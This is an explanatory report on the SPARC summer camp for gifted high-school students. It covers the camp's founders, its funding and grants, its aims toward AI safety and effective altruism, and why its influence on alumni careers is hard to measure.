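# SPARC alumni in AI safety, machine learning and effective altruism

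## What SPARC is, whom it admits and what it set out to do

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a free summer camp in California for about 30 high-school students a year, most of them exceptionally good at mathematics. It began in 2012. Students take classes in math and computer science alongside classes on how to reason, make decisions and get on with other people. Several of the founders worried about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and hoped that some students would go on to work in AI safety, meaning research and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some also had a strong interest in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good and counts AI risk among its main causes. (SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a different program with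 a confusingly similar name.)

### The camp and the people who run it

SPARC announced on its home page that its 2026 session would run from July 22 to August 1 at California State University, East Bay, the same campus it gave for 2024. In a 2026 funding appeal on Manifund, a website where donors back individual projects, the staff put the cost at $100,000 to $150,000 a year, which at the upper end is about $450 per student per day. Students pay nothing, not even for room and board. Evan Chen, who was a student at the camp in 2013 and 2014 and a counselor in 2015, told prospective applicants this in *Things SPARC* in 2016.

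In *SPARC*, an undated set of slides about the camp, Christiano counted 30 hours of class over 12 days, or two and a half hours a day. Labs, activities and a lot of discussion took up the rest. The organizers came to think conversations after class often did more for students than the classes did, so they scheduled one-on-one time. In 2017, at the suggestion of a former student who had joined the staff, they made half the classes optional, and the classrooms stayed full.

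Chen's list of what the camp taught in his years ranges from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to posture. Students practiced "aversion factoring", which means working out why one avoids something, such as exercise, and then fixing the cause. They also climbed trees in a class on expanding their comfort zones.

*Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018) names five founders: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang. In the camp's first years, Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley, Steinhardt at Stanford and Zhang at MIT. Critch and Salamon had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and helped organize the camp. All five are instructors, not alumni, so their careers in AI are not evidence of the camp's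 effect on its students. Neither are the careers of guest teachers such as John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who taught a class on optimization.

For years the camp relied on volunteers. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* (2016), a page about a grant to the camp, puts SPARC's 2015 budget at approximately $90,000 and reports that it had no full-time staff. Salamon was the only one of the five founders who was paid, and her main job was running CFAR, which received grants on the camp's behalf. SPARC became a separate nonprofit corporation in July 2024. The corporation's first tax filing, as reproduced in Siviq's *Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition Inc* (2025), lists three unpaid officers, with Zhang as president at two hours a week. Zhang, now a mathematics professor at San Jose State University, also directs the camp.

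SPARC first ran in 2012, although Open Philanthropy wrote in May 2016 that it had existed for three years, which would suggest a start in 2013. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists the first camp on August 6–13, 2012, and three more before the grant. Critch also called 2012 the first running, on a page written to plan the 2013 camp. On Manifund, the staff claim a session "each year since 2012". The timeline gives dates for every summer through 2019, but the claim for the pandemic summers that followed relies on the staff's statement.

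### Admission

According to Borderless' *SPARC Summer Program*, a listing for students, the 2026 camp was open to applicants from any country who were in high school or had not finished their first year of university, though SPARC generally takes students from 11th grade upward. They applied in writing by January 24, and some then had a short interview. SPARC did not ask for grades, test scores or recommendation letters. It invited applicants to describe accomplishments, projects or awards they were proud of, and it has historically looked for people who are curious, self-reflective, or good at simplifying and solving hard problems.

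The resulting intake was less open than this sounds. In 2012 one of the organizers wrote, in the comments under *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, that they had filled their capacity for top students by mailing invitations to people they wanted. Contest results weighed heavily in the early screening. Critch described the camp as one for students "with top national rankings on mathematics competitions". Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that many students had scored highly among US participants in national or international contests. In 2018 Davey made the stronger claim that most had won olympiads in math or computing.

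The latest and most precise figure comes from the 2026 appeal: three of the roughly 30 students, or about one in ten, had already attended the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for high-school students. A country may send at most six contestants a year. The United States has about four million teenagers in each year of age, so its team amounts to one or two in a million.

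Far more students win a medal in a national contest than reach the IMO, so the gap between that tenth and Davey's "most" does not show that the standard has dropped. Zhang told Davey that he and his colleagues had also experimented with admitting excellent writers and original thinkers, who he said "bring something that the Math Olympiad kids don't have".

SPARC's students stand out for their interests as well as their talent. The staff write on Manifund that their students are interested in fields like consciousness, policy and mechanistic interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers, is a recognized branch of AI safety research. A teenager who already cares about it may have been heading for AI safety before the camp began, which makes a later career there harder to credit to the camp.

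### The original aim

Two months before the first session, the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit working on AI risk and since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented SPARC as a way to spend money on reducing that risk. *Reaching young math/compsci talent* argues that making advanced AI safe would take new mathematics, so the institute needed mathematicians. It wanted young ones because it thought they were more open to radical ideas, less entrenched in careers and better at inventing new math. A camp would reach them for roughly $30,000, between a fifth and a third of what SPARC costs now. The institute planned no classes on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, but expected the camp to draw students "toward efficient altruism in general".

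A commenter asked why this should work better than letting established math camps such as Ross and PROMYS do the teaching and recruiting some of their students later. Someone on the camp's side replied that those programs taught other things and "don't put these young students into contact with us". When asked what measure of effectiveness they had in mind, the commenter had no good one to offer, so neither side had a way to tell whether the camp would succeed.

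The people who taught at SPARC may not all have been motivated by the institute's interest in recruits. Critch's plan for 2013 had three objectives. Students would learn mathematical tools for thinking about large decisions, such as the merits of a public policy or the efficiency of a charity. They would learn to notice cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment. They would also practice productivity and social skills so that they could join teams working on important problems. Machine learning appears in the plan only as one of the tools. In an undated appeal, *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising*, Critch traced the camp to a related worry that mathematically gifted young people keep their analytical skills in a compartment and never apply them to their own lives or to the world. He also gave AI safety there as an example of a problem that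 needs such people.

The plainest statement of an AI aim is in the project summary for a grant. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, recommended $88,050 to Steinhardt for the camp. *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016), published on the institute's website, includes the summary. According to the summary, AI's effect on society depends on the "sociological state" of the research field as well as its technical state, so the next generation of AI researchers had to be thoughtful and safety-conscious. The applicants therefore proposed a summer program for extraordinarily gifted students, such as IMO competitors. It would emphasize AI, the correction of cognitive biases, and the choice of a career with high positive impact, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration". Many classes would cover AI and related technical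 areas, and two would deal specifically with AI's impact on society.

That proposal combines two hopes. Some students might become AI safety researchers, and others might become ordinary AI researchers who would make the field safer by being careful. In his slides, Christiano argues only for the second. He wrote that one can identify high-school students with "a significant probability of becoming top researchers", and that more thoughtful researchers will make technology more beneficial. By this reasoning, an alumnus who builds commercial AI systems could be a success for the camp if SPARC made that person more thoughtful, but a job title is poor evidence of that.

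Christiano's first premise is easy to accept, given whom the camp admits. The middle step of his argument, that 12 days at 16 or 17 will make someone a more thoughtful researcher years later, is doubtful. The slides are tentative about this. Many students would "possibly" get a head start of several years in thinking rigorously about a broad range of topics, and the hope was that those who wanted to affect the world would do so more effectively.

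### How the aim widened

AI safety took up more of the timetable over the years. The Singularity Institute had ruled out classes on existential risk for 2012, and Christiano noted in his slides that explicit discussion of the impacts and ethics of AI was new that year. Davey counted more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk across 2016 and 2017. Steinhardt taught TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks, and Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding".

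Over the same period the stated purpose grew broader. People around CFAR had started the camp to get math students interested in AI safety and EA. By 2018 Zhang was telling Davey that the official aim was to make students "future leaders in their communities", whether in AI, academia, medicine or law. He said the instructors had many conversations about EA with students, "but we don't push the students to become EA", and Davey reported that they didn't push careers in AI either. Davey was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had funded the camp, so this is a friendly account. It is still consistent with the grant proposal, since a teacher can present a career as a leading option without pressing anyone to take it. In March 2018 Chen added a note to his post warning that SPARC had "changed direction substantially" since 2015, but he did not explain how. By then ESPR, a similar European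 program inspired by SPARC, was explicitly focused on AI risk.

SPARC's recent home pages describe a chance for talented high schoolers "to develop quantitative skills and apply them to the world", and the mission in its 2024 tax filing is nearly the same. The home pages mention neither AI nor effective altruism. In a funding appeal on Manifund, however, the staff list four skills they emphasize beyond math and science: estimation, causal inference, AI literacy ("more safety oriented") and agency, by which they mean a student's sense of being able to act beyond school. To develop agency, they encourage students to run their own projects. Past students have put up a zip line to carry food between buildings, and others set out to fold the largest origami dragon in the world.

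AI safety keeps a firm place in this program, largely through the people who teach it. The instructors for those classes have worked at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and at BlueDot, which runs courses on the subject. Other staff include employees of MATS and of Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability. Guest speakers have come from Anthropic, one of the frontier labs, as people in the field call the companies that train the most capable AI models. (OpenAI, another, had supplied speakers by 2018.)

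Finance is just as visible. A former Jane Street trader teaches a class on markets, at least one staff member works at the trading firm Hudson River Trading, and Citadel has sent speakers. The appeal also lists $120,000 from "quant sponsors", firms that trade on mathematical models. That would cover most or all of a year's costs, and the staff write that they would rather not have these firms as their only sponsors.

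## Where former students are publicly known to work

SPARC has offered roughly 450 places, at about 30 a year over the 15 summers from 2012 to 2026. Davey gave a range of 30 to 35 students a year in 2018, so the total could be as high as 525. The number of people is lower because some students came twice, as Chen did in 2013 and 2014. SPARC has not published how many others returned, but if one place in ten went to a returning student, 450 places would mean about 405 people.

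Many former students are too young to have a career. Most of those who came in 2022 or later, which covers five summers and about 150 places, are probably still at school or university. The remaining 300 or so places went to people who are now old enough to have finished a first degree, the oldest of whom are in their early thirties.

SPARC does not publish a list of alumni in these fields or a count of the careers its alumni chose. It mentions researchers and company founders among its alumni on its home page and in its Manifund appeal, but names none of them. The camp has a good reason to withhold names, since the students were minors, but it could still publish totals. Without those, the only way to learn where alumni went is to look them up one by one.

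### Who counts as an alumnus

A person counts as an alumnus here only if they or a reliable publication has said they attended SPARC as a student. Being friends with alumni is not enough, and neither is an olympiad medal, since plenty of medalists never attended.

Having worked at the camp does not show that someone was a student there either. For instance, the owner of the personal website csvoss reports teaching at SPARC and graduating from MIT in 2015. If the degree took the usual four years, they started it in 2011, a year before the first camp, and so were almost certainly never a student there.

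The rule matters most for the current staff, some of whom work in AI safety or trading. The organizers do not say on Manifund whether any of them first came to SPARC as students. Some may have, because SPARC has hired its own alumni before, but counting them in the AI safety and trading columns would be guesswork.

### The documented cases

At least two people, Evan Chen and Ofer Grossman, clearly meet the criteria. Others may have mentioned the camp in a podcast or on an old CV.

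The source for Chen's attendance is his own blog post. He now works mostly in mathematics education. *What I'm up to now* (Chen, 2026), a page he last updated in June, lists three jobs. He runs OTIS, an olympiad training program that had around 800 students in its latest year, and is head writer for OMEGA, a new organization developing a series of math contests for students in the United States. He also consults for Axiom Math, a company that builds AI systems to do mathematics, where his work with the mathematician Ken Ono has led to several papers.

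The Axiom job is the closest that either man comes to machine learning. Chen explains on the same page that he is most interested in using AI for formalization, which means writing proofs in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. He wants a practical way to verify and digitize proofs, and is less keen on testing whether language models can earn medals on contest problems. Formal proof also has uses in AI safety, where researchers would like guarantees about how software behaves, but Chen doesn't give that as his reason. His consulting therefore belongs under AI for mathematics, and nothing he has written there supports calling it safety work.

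Davey called Grossman a SPARC alum in a 2018 article but gave no year of attendance. According to *Ofer Grossman*, the Hertz Foundation's profile of him as one of its fellows, he has a PhD in theoretical computer science from MIT and founded Advanced Math Tutoring, a company that matches high-level olympiad students with tutors. The profile is undated but lists an award from 2024, so the company is probably still his main work in 2026. The foundation mentions SPARC only as a place where he teaches, so without Davey's article he would not meet the test.

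Grossman researched the role of randomness in computation. Many fast algorithms make random choices as they run, and he worked on removing that randomness or on making algorithms that use it give the same answer nearly every time. This is mathematics that is not closely related to training neural networks, and even less related to AI safety.

In a third case, Davey wrote that "a few AI-oriented alumni" had recently founded AlphaSheets, a start-up making a collaborative, programmable spreadsheet for finance. He did not name them, and a list of the company's founders would not show which of them had attended SPARC, so none can be counted individually. He also mentioned students who were leading a "hacker house" with people in Silicon Valley, without saying who they were or what they were building.

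That leaves no named former student at an AI safety organization, a frontier lab, an effective altruism group or a trading firm. It is therefore not possible to separate former students who work on safety from those at the same lab who work on capabilities, meaning building more powerful models. The true numbers are very unlikely to be zero, given who the camp admits, who teaches there, and that some former students are now old enough to have careers.

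### Why named cases give no rate

A longer list would still not reveal what share of alumni work in AI safety. People tend to mention a summer camp in a biography when their readers will have heard of it, and SPARC is better known around AI safety and effective altruism than it is in, say, medicine. Suppose that 50 of 450 former students worked in AI safety and half of them mentioned the camp in public, while only one in twenty of the other 400 did so. There would then be 45 visible alumni, 25 of them in AI safety. A reader of their biographies would conclude that more than half of SPARC's students went into the field, when the real figure was one in nine. (These numbers are invented to show the size of the problem.)

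The two actual cases instead involve math contests and the camp itself. Chen wrote about SPARC because people kept asking him what he had learned there, and many of his readers are olympiad students who might apply. Grossman appears in Davey's article because he had joined the staff. Both men came back to work at the camp and now teach the kind of teenager it admits. An alumnus who went home after 12 days and later joined a lab would have had much less reason to mention the camp.

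### A survey from the other direction

One way around this problem is to ask people already in the field how they got there. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy, the camp's largest known funder from 2016 to 2024, surveyed 217 people, most of them involved in or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future and includes much of AI safety. Respondents first described, in their own words, what had most increased the good they expected to do, beginning with their teenage years. They then rated 34 organizations, written works and discussion venues connected with effective altruism.

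SPARC is not among the ten influences that Eli Rose singled out as the strongest in *Introduction & Takeaways*. CFAR, which helped organize the camp, is in the second tier, but Open Philanthropy attributed that to CFAR's main workshops and its support for two other programs. In the free-text answers, there was no influence from that community that many respondents named and the funder had left off its list. So SPARC was either on the list but outside the top ten, or left off it and mentioned by few respondents.

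"Few" could still be a meaningful number for a camp this small. CFAR came third, fourth or fifth in one unweighted ranking of the most important factors, although fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents listed it. Half a dozen alumni who credited SPARC could have been in the sample without showing up in anything Open Philanthropy published, because it released only the top ten scores on each measure. It worried that readers would judge the low scorers too harshly, but offered to discuss sharing more with people who needed the data for their work.

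The timing was also poor for counting SPARC's students. Rose thought that most of the influences the survey recorded dated from 2015 to 2018. A 17-year-old who attended in 2016 would have been 21 when the survey went out. Invitations went mainly to people whom the funder or its advisers already knew and expected to do unusually valuable work, and someone still finishing a degree had had little time to come to their attention. Respondents also reported their own influences, so the survey would have missed an alumnus who worked in AI safety but did not credit SPARC.

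## What the camp and its funders have said about its effects

### The camp's own claims

On its 2026 home page, SPARC describes its alumni as "world-class researchers and leaders of high valuation companies", wording it also used in 2024. The staff make a slightly weaker claim in their Manifund appeal, writing that alumni have gone on "to found high valuation companies and publish notable research".

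SPARC doesn't say how many alumni it means or what valuation it counts as high. Two good researchers and two company heads would be enough to make the home page accurate. About 300 places went to people who are now old enough to have careers, and many of them had excelled in national contests as teenagers, so the claim is very probably true. It would probably also be true of a similar group who had not attended SPARC. Neither statement about alumni mentions AI safety or effective altruism, although the staff describe their AI safety classes elsewhere in the appeal.

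The appeal also contains smaller claims that are easier to check. SPARC has supported students who ran math competitions at their colleges, built retreats for hackers and writers, or helped international and lower-income alumni apply to American colleges. The staff took part in this work and can vouch for it. They also write that personal projects at camp give students the confidence to pursue more ambitious ones later, but they offer no follow-up of former students to support this causal claim. The only failure they discuss is the camp closing, which they think would most likely happen because the instructors had moved on to other things.

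Zhang, the director, was more cautious in 2018. He told Davey that groups of students with different interests were using SPARC's resources and forming social circles, "and we don't quite know what they'll become". He was excited about the next five years. SPARC has not published an account of what became of the groups.

### The 2016 grant

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given the fullest public reasoning about what the camp might achieve. It recommended four grants for SPARC between 2016 and 2024, totaling $1.744 million. The first was $304,000 over two years, paid through CFAR. Of that, $137,000 was meant for 2016, about one and a half times the camp's entire 2015 budget.

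Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016) describes a grant that would pay half the cost of a full-time logistics manager, with CFAR paying the other half, and would also cover alumni events, travel and unexpected costs. SPARC had no reserves, and the grant would let it start saving the money it raised from companies.

Open Philanthropy expected the camp to broaden the horizons of some students with "extremely high potential" and hoped they would do more good as a result. It was especially interested in whether they might become more aware of effective altruism and the issues important to that movement, including the risks of advanced AI. Interest in effective altruism might then lead them to causes that Open Philanthropy was likely to support. It did not predict how many students would respond this way, or that any would take a job in AI safety.

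Open Philanthropy said SPARC's impact was "difficult for us to assess" because the program was only a few years old and its students were still in high school. It relied instead on the students' backgrounds, its high opinion of several instructors, and conversations with contacts who knew the camp. Nick Beckstead, one of its program officers, also spoke with SPARC's staff about the program, its finances and its plans. Some of the contacts may have been former students, but Open Philanthropy does not mention interviewing or surveying any.

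The evidence that the students were talented is strong, since contest results are hard to fake. The evidence that SPARC would change what they did with their lives was mostly the funder's trust in their teachers. That trust is a reasonable basis for a first grant to a young program, but it doesn't show what effect the teachers had.

Part of Open Philanthropy's case for the grant was that a logistics manager would give several instructors more time for other work it considered important. This was the first of the grant's six goals. Four others concerned the camp's organization, reserves, capacity to expand and reliance on a few volunteers. Only one, holding more events for alumni, was meant to increase the camp's effect on participants.

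Open Philanthropy planned to follow up with five questions:

1. Who became the logistics manager, and how well was that person doing?
2. Who managed the new employee, and was the management effective?
3. What had SPARC accomplished because of the manager that it might not have accomplished before?
4. How much time had the manager saved the people running the camp?
5. How had the corporate fundraising gone?

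None of the questions is about alumni careers or whether students had become more aware of effective altruism. The third is about what would have happened otherwise, but it concerns an employee rather than the students. The questions suit a grant that paid largely for a logistics hire, and Open Philanthropy's main reservation was about CFAR's ability to manage that person. Two years was also too short to learn much about careers, since a 17-year-old who attended in 2016 would have been 19 when the grant ended.

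### The grants of 2018 and 2022

By 2018 the camp's first students were about 23, so there should have been some evidence of what they had gone on to do. Open Philanthropy reported none when it renewed its support that year with $560,000 over two years. It referred readers to its 2016 write-up for its reasons and repeated its hopes from that year almost word for word, but no longer mentioned AI risk. That omission may mean nothing, because the announcement was a paragraph long and was not written by the people who investigated the grant. The larger sum suggests that Open Philanthropy was pleased with SPARC, but it did not publish answers to its five questions in the announcement, so outsiders can't tell why.

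The largest grant, $700,000 over two years, followed in August 2022. Good Ventures, the foundation that gives through Open Philanthropy, announced it in *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)*. The announcement's only sentence on what the camp might do for students states that Open Philanthropy believed SPARC might lead them to take up projects and ideas connected with effective altruism or longtermism. Working on projects is a more demanding outcome than the awareness hoped for in 2016. The announcement offers no evidence that alumni had done so, although the oldest were by then about 27.

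This grant provided $350,000 a year, more than twice what the staff now say a session costs. Good Ventures gives no breakdown, so the rest may have gone to salaries, alumni events or reserves, or the camp may have cost more then.

The $1.744 million may slightly understate Open Philanthropy's contribution. CFAR was to pay its half of the logistics manager's cost from its general budget, and Open Philanthropy lists three general grants to CFAR totaling $2.41 million. Open Philanthropy also gave CFAR $340,000 for ESPR, the similar camp in Europe.

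### The exit grant and the trading firms

In August 2024, a month after SPARC became a separate nonprofit, it received $180,000 directly. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* (2024) calls this an "exit grant" for operational support. It gives no reason for the exit and, unlike the three earlier announcements, does not mention any hopes for what students would go on to do. At the costs the staff now report, the money would have paid for between one and two sessions.

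A funder may make an exit grant for reasons other than disappointment. When Open Philanthropy gave a $150,000 exit grant to Future of Research, a group that wants to improve how science works, it explained that it had paid less attention to science policy than expected and did not feel able to evaluate the group properly. Open Philanthropy published no similar explanation for SPARC.

Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, because working in so many areas had overstretched its leaders. It said the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work" and that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it. The announcement does not mention SPARC, but Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, names the camp as part of a rationality community that Good Ventures had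 stopped funding. Todd had recently advised another fund on its grants, but he drew up the categories himself. Based on his account, SPARC probably lost its funding in a wider withdrawal. The account does not establish why Good Ventures withdrew from this camp, and neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears to have explained that since.

Companies were a minor source of money for SPARC when Open Philanthropy began funding it. In 2016 the camp expected to raise in the low tens of thousands of dollars a year from companies and about $30,000 a year from the Future of Life Institute. Ten years later, the only funding the staff list on Manifund is the $120,000 from trading firms. They say new donations would supplement students' projects during and after the 2026 session.

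The staff do not say who the sponsors are or what they expect in return. Trading firms compete for people who are very good at mathematics, so early contact with these students is presumably useful to them. Unlike Open Philanthropy, the firms have no obvious reason to care whether a student takes up AI safety, which gives the camp a good reason to want a second source of money. Nothing public suggests, however, that the sponsors have influenced what the camp teaches.

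### Why there is no published evaluation

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published an evaluation of the SPARC grants, either under that name or as Open Philanthropy. This is in line with its general practice, so it is no sign that SPARC did badly. Davis (2018) explained on Open Philanthropy's blog that the organization had first expected to publish an in-depth review of how each grant performed, but changed its approach as the early grants ended. One reason was its "hits-based" giving, in which a funder accepts that many grants will achieve little as long as a few achieve a great deal. Holding each recipient to account is less useful under that approach.

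CFAR published something like an evaluation of its other programs, a set of case studies (CFAR 2017) that profiled alumni whose work was relevant to existential risk and compared their paths with guesses about what they would have done without CFAR. Patrick LaVictoire, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working there from about 30% to about 60%, but warned that he might not be good at such estimates. CFAR picked people who had already gone into relevant work, so the profiles can't show how often its workshops had this effect. They also don't mention SPARC, whose oldest alumni were then only about 22. A similar study of SPARC alumni would be far more informative now, especially if SPARC asked everyone from its early years and not just the successes.

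### The expected-value case

Without a measured effect, the best argument for funding the camp is about expected value. If a camp costs *c* per student, changes a student's career with probability *p*, and each change is worth *v*, then it is worth funding when the expected benefit per student, *p* × *v*, is greater than *c*. Open Philanthropy did not publish a calculation for SPARC, but its reasoning fits this form.

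The four grants come to about $5,800 per place, assuming 30 students a year over the ten summers from 2016 to 2025. If a funder would pay $1 million for one more exceptionally able person to spend a career on AI safety, SPARC would need to redirect about one student in 170, or fewer than two of the 300, into such a career to justify all four grants. The $1 million figure is invented, and a funder could defend a much higher or lower one.

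That is a modest requirement. A small number of people often produce a large share of the important work in a technical field, and SPARC admits teenagers who are unusually likely to be among them. Most have not yet chosen a degree, so a good conversation could still change their plans. The calculation also leaves out some benefits, such as the time instructors save and the more thoughtful approach that Christiano hopes students will take if they become ordinary AI researchers.

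The argument also explains why Open Philanthropy had so little evidence in 2016. If it redirected one student in 170, a camp of 30 would redirect someone about once every six years. It could easily have redirected nobody in its first four summers and still have been a good investment.

The same arithmetic makes the argument very hard to refute. If the true rate were one in 1,700, each changed career would have cost about $10 million, and nothing SPARC or its funders have published would distinguish that camp from a camp that was worth the money. Evidence that the students are brilliant supports a high *v* but is little help in estimating *p*, which is the number in doubt. Good instructors make a higher *p* more plausible, but only information about what students went on to do, and why, could show how high it is.

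Both numbers must also exclude what would have happened without SPARC. A student who was already heading for AI safety does not count towards *p*, and one who would otherwise have done excellent medical research adds less to *v*. Some changes could be losses from the funder's point of view. A teenager who discovers machine learning at SPARC might later make AI systems more powerful without making them safer. If that happened as often as moves into safety, and did as much harm as those moves did good, the two effects would cancel out.

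Finally, a positive expected value does not justify a grant if the same money could do more elsewhere. A graduate student choosing a first research topic is several years closer to a career than a high-school student, so a funder would learn sooner whether its money had made a difference. The high-school student, however, may be easier to influence and has more working years ahead. Open Philanthropy's write-ups of the four grants do not compare SPARC with programs for older students.

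## How much of the outcome can be credited to the camp

SPARC's effect on its students is the difference between what they went on to do and what they would have done without the camp. Nobody can observe the second, so every estimate depends on a guess, and a small change in that guess can eliminate most of the estimated effect.

Suppose that 30 of 450 students went into AI safety. (All these numbers are invented except the 450, which is roughly how many places SPARC has offered.) If 4% of equally able and interested teenagers enter the field without the camp, 18 of the 450 would have done so anyway, and the camp accounts for the other 12. At 6%, 27 would have entered anyway, and the camp accounts for three. At 7%, about 32 would have entered anyway, which would mean that SPARC put slightly more students off the field than it drew in. A complete list of alumni careers would replace the invented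 30 with a real number, but it would not show how many would have entered the field without the camp.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide to careers in recruiting and training people for the field, contains a similar calculation for BlueDot. BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. The guide credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 of those careers, assuming the courses made each person 10% more likely to join the field, a figure chosen to look modest. For SPARC, both the size of this effect and the number of alumni in the field are unknown.

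How much credit SPARC deserves also depends on when an alumnus attended. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand by 2025. A gifted 17-year-old in 2012 was unlikely to come across such a small field, whereas one in 2026 has probably heard about AI risk many times before applying to a camp. An early alumnus who works in AI safety is therefore better evidence of SPARC's influence than a recent one.

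### How a camp could change a career

SPARC introduces students to AI risk before most of them have chosen a degree. They meet researchers who may later recommend a paper, an internship or a job, and they make friends with similar interests. Alumni events can keep those friendships going for years.

Some evidence suggests that meeting people matters. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of what had influenced people's careers, about 30% of the credit that Rose could assign to a category went to specific people they had dealt with directly, and about 15% went to written works. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) suggests this may be because in-person programs often lead people who had followed the subject online in a detached way to take a career change seriously. She calls this speculation from anecdotes, and she works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds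 such programs.

The rival explanation is that SPARC admits people who were already on their way, as some students' interest in mechanistic interpretability suggests.

A camp can influence someone who was already interested in its ideas. Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that ESPR, SPARC's European counterpart, was one of the main influences on his path into AI safety. He attended at 17 or 18 and came away with ideas about ambition and clear thinking, and with personal ties to the community. But he had already discovered effective altruism and LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, at 14, and after the camp he still expected to go into finance. He then joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge, had a careers call with 80,000 Hours, and came close to accepting a job at Jane Street, but instead spent a year on AI safety internships.

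It is hard to say how much credit ESPR deserves for that career. If Nanda would have become a trader had any one of the camp, the student group or the call been missing, then three organizations could each truthfully claim the whole career. A funder who added up their claims would count three researchers instead of one. SPARC alumni who enter AI safety have probably also passed through several such programs, so other organizations could include the 12 careers in the example above in their own totals.

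A camp may also bring forward a career that would have happened anyway. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner, although he would probably have entered the field eventually. Counting only changed careers would give those programs no credit for him. SPARC's students are younger than most fellowship recipients, so the camp could save them more years, or it could come too early to affect when they start work.

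### What former students have said

Chen gives the most detailed public account by a former student. In 2016 he estimated that "maybe 1/4" of the life skills he regularly used came from SPARC, and he attributed the rest to math contests and living in college dorms. He had become more reflective, more careful with his time and more willing to take unconventional paths, and had learned to tell 90% confidence from 70%. He thought the peer group was more valuable than people realized, because it is very hard to become good at reflection on your own.

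This is good evidence that the camp can affect how a student thinks and works. Chen had also attended MOP, the training camp for the US olympiad team, and wrote that many students who had been to both thought they had learned more at SPARC. But his list does not include AI safety or effective altruism, and the quarter is a quarter of his skills, which is weak evidence about his choice of career. He also wrote that there were surely other effects, but that he found them hard to notice because it had been so long since he "had to live life pre-SPARC". All testimony of this kind has the same problem.

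In his March 2018 note, he called the description "significantly less accurate", partly because his views and values had changed substantially. He left the post up and advised readers to take it with a grain of salt. He didn't say which parts he no longer believed, so his figure of a quarter could have fallen to a fifth or to almost nothing.

Another former student posted an invitation to apply a year after attending. The student had been reading about the same ideas online before the camp, but had not expected discussing them with people of the same age to matter so much. The student wrote that you may know in theory that ambitious people are working on interesting things, but it does not become real until you meet them. This account closely fits Bergal's speculation, but it also fits the rival explanation, because the student was a committed reader of rationalist material before SPARC could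 have had any effect.

Both accounts come from people recommending the camp to applicants. Critical accounts are much harder to find, and the closest to one from a former student is Chen's own note. This is only weak evidence that everyone was happy, because a student who was bored for 12 days has little reason to write about it years later, and one who had a bad time may prefer not to. In the 2020 survey, Rose found that respondents reported negative feelings and effects more often for organizations and writings associated with rationalist ideas than for others. SPARC grew out of the rationalist community, but Rose did not publish any results about the camp itself.

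### What the surveys can measure

The 2019 EA Survey, an online questionnaire for people involved in effective altruism, asked where they had first heard of the movement. Two of the 2,137 people who answered wrote in SPARC. That is few even for a small program, which had offered about 240 places by then, but it is best read as a minimum because SPARC was not a listed option and respondents had to choose "Other" and type the name. Someone who first heard about effective altruism from an instructor at the camp could have ticked "Personal Contact" instead, the most common answer at 14%.

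The question also misses people who had heard of the movement before a program got them more involved. Only 0.2% of respondents first heard of effective altruism at EA Global, the movement's main conference series, yet around 10% said the conferences were important in getting them involved. A camp whose applicants already read rationalist blogs could show the same pattern.

Nearly 90% of the 242 people invited to take Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey completed it, and many spent two or three hours on it. Respondents had to make a rough counterfactual judgment by naming influences that had raised their expected impact above the "default outcome" for people of similar ability and background, such as their siblings or classmates. For SPARC alumni, that would mean comparing themselves with other olympiad students who did not attend.

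People find it difficult to say what influenced them most. In a sample of 50 responses, about a fifth of respondents named one organization, work or forum as a top influence when answering freely, then ranked a different one above it when shown a list. An alumnus who sincerely credits SPARC might have credited something else if asked differently.

The results on age are more encouraging for a high-school camp. Rose reports that 9% of respondents had encountered effective altruism or related ideas by age 16, and that the average respondent first heard of them at about 20. On average, respondents said the best age for them would have been 16, which is close to the age at which SPARC reaches students. Many wished they had known before university, when they could still have chosen to study something different.

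The figure of 16 is less reliable than it looks. Many respondents answered in words, and the analysts coded "in high school" as 16 and "the earlier the better" as 12. People who now hold these ideas may also overestimate how receptive they would have been as teenagers. Five respondents wished they had heard of these ideas later, and three of them had heard by 18.

A larger problem is that, as Rose acknowledges, the survey consists mainly of success stories. It includes few people who encountered the ideas and drifted away, and none whom the ideas repelled completely. Open Philanthropy did not publish a figure for SPARC, and even if it had, the number of successful people who credit the camp would not show how often the camp succeeds.

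The same team ran a similar survey of 329 people in 2023. Bergal published a longer table of the influences that respondents named, unprompted, among their top four. University groups led with 82 mentions. ESPR had seven, and the Atlas Fellowship, another program for talented high-school students, had six. So at least a few people working on or drawn to these problems count a program for teenagers among their main influences.

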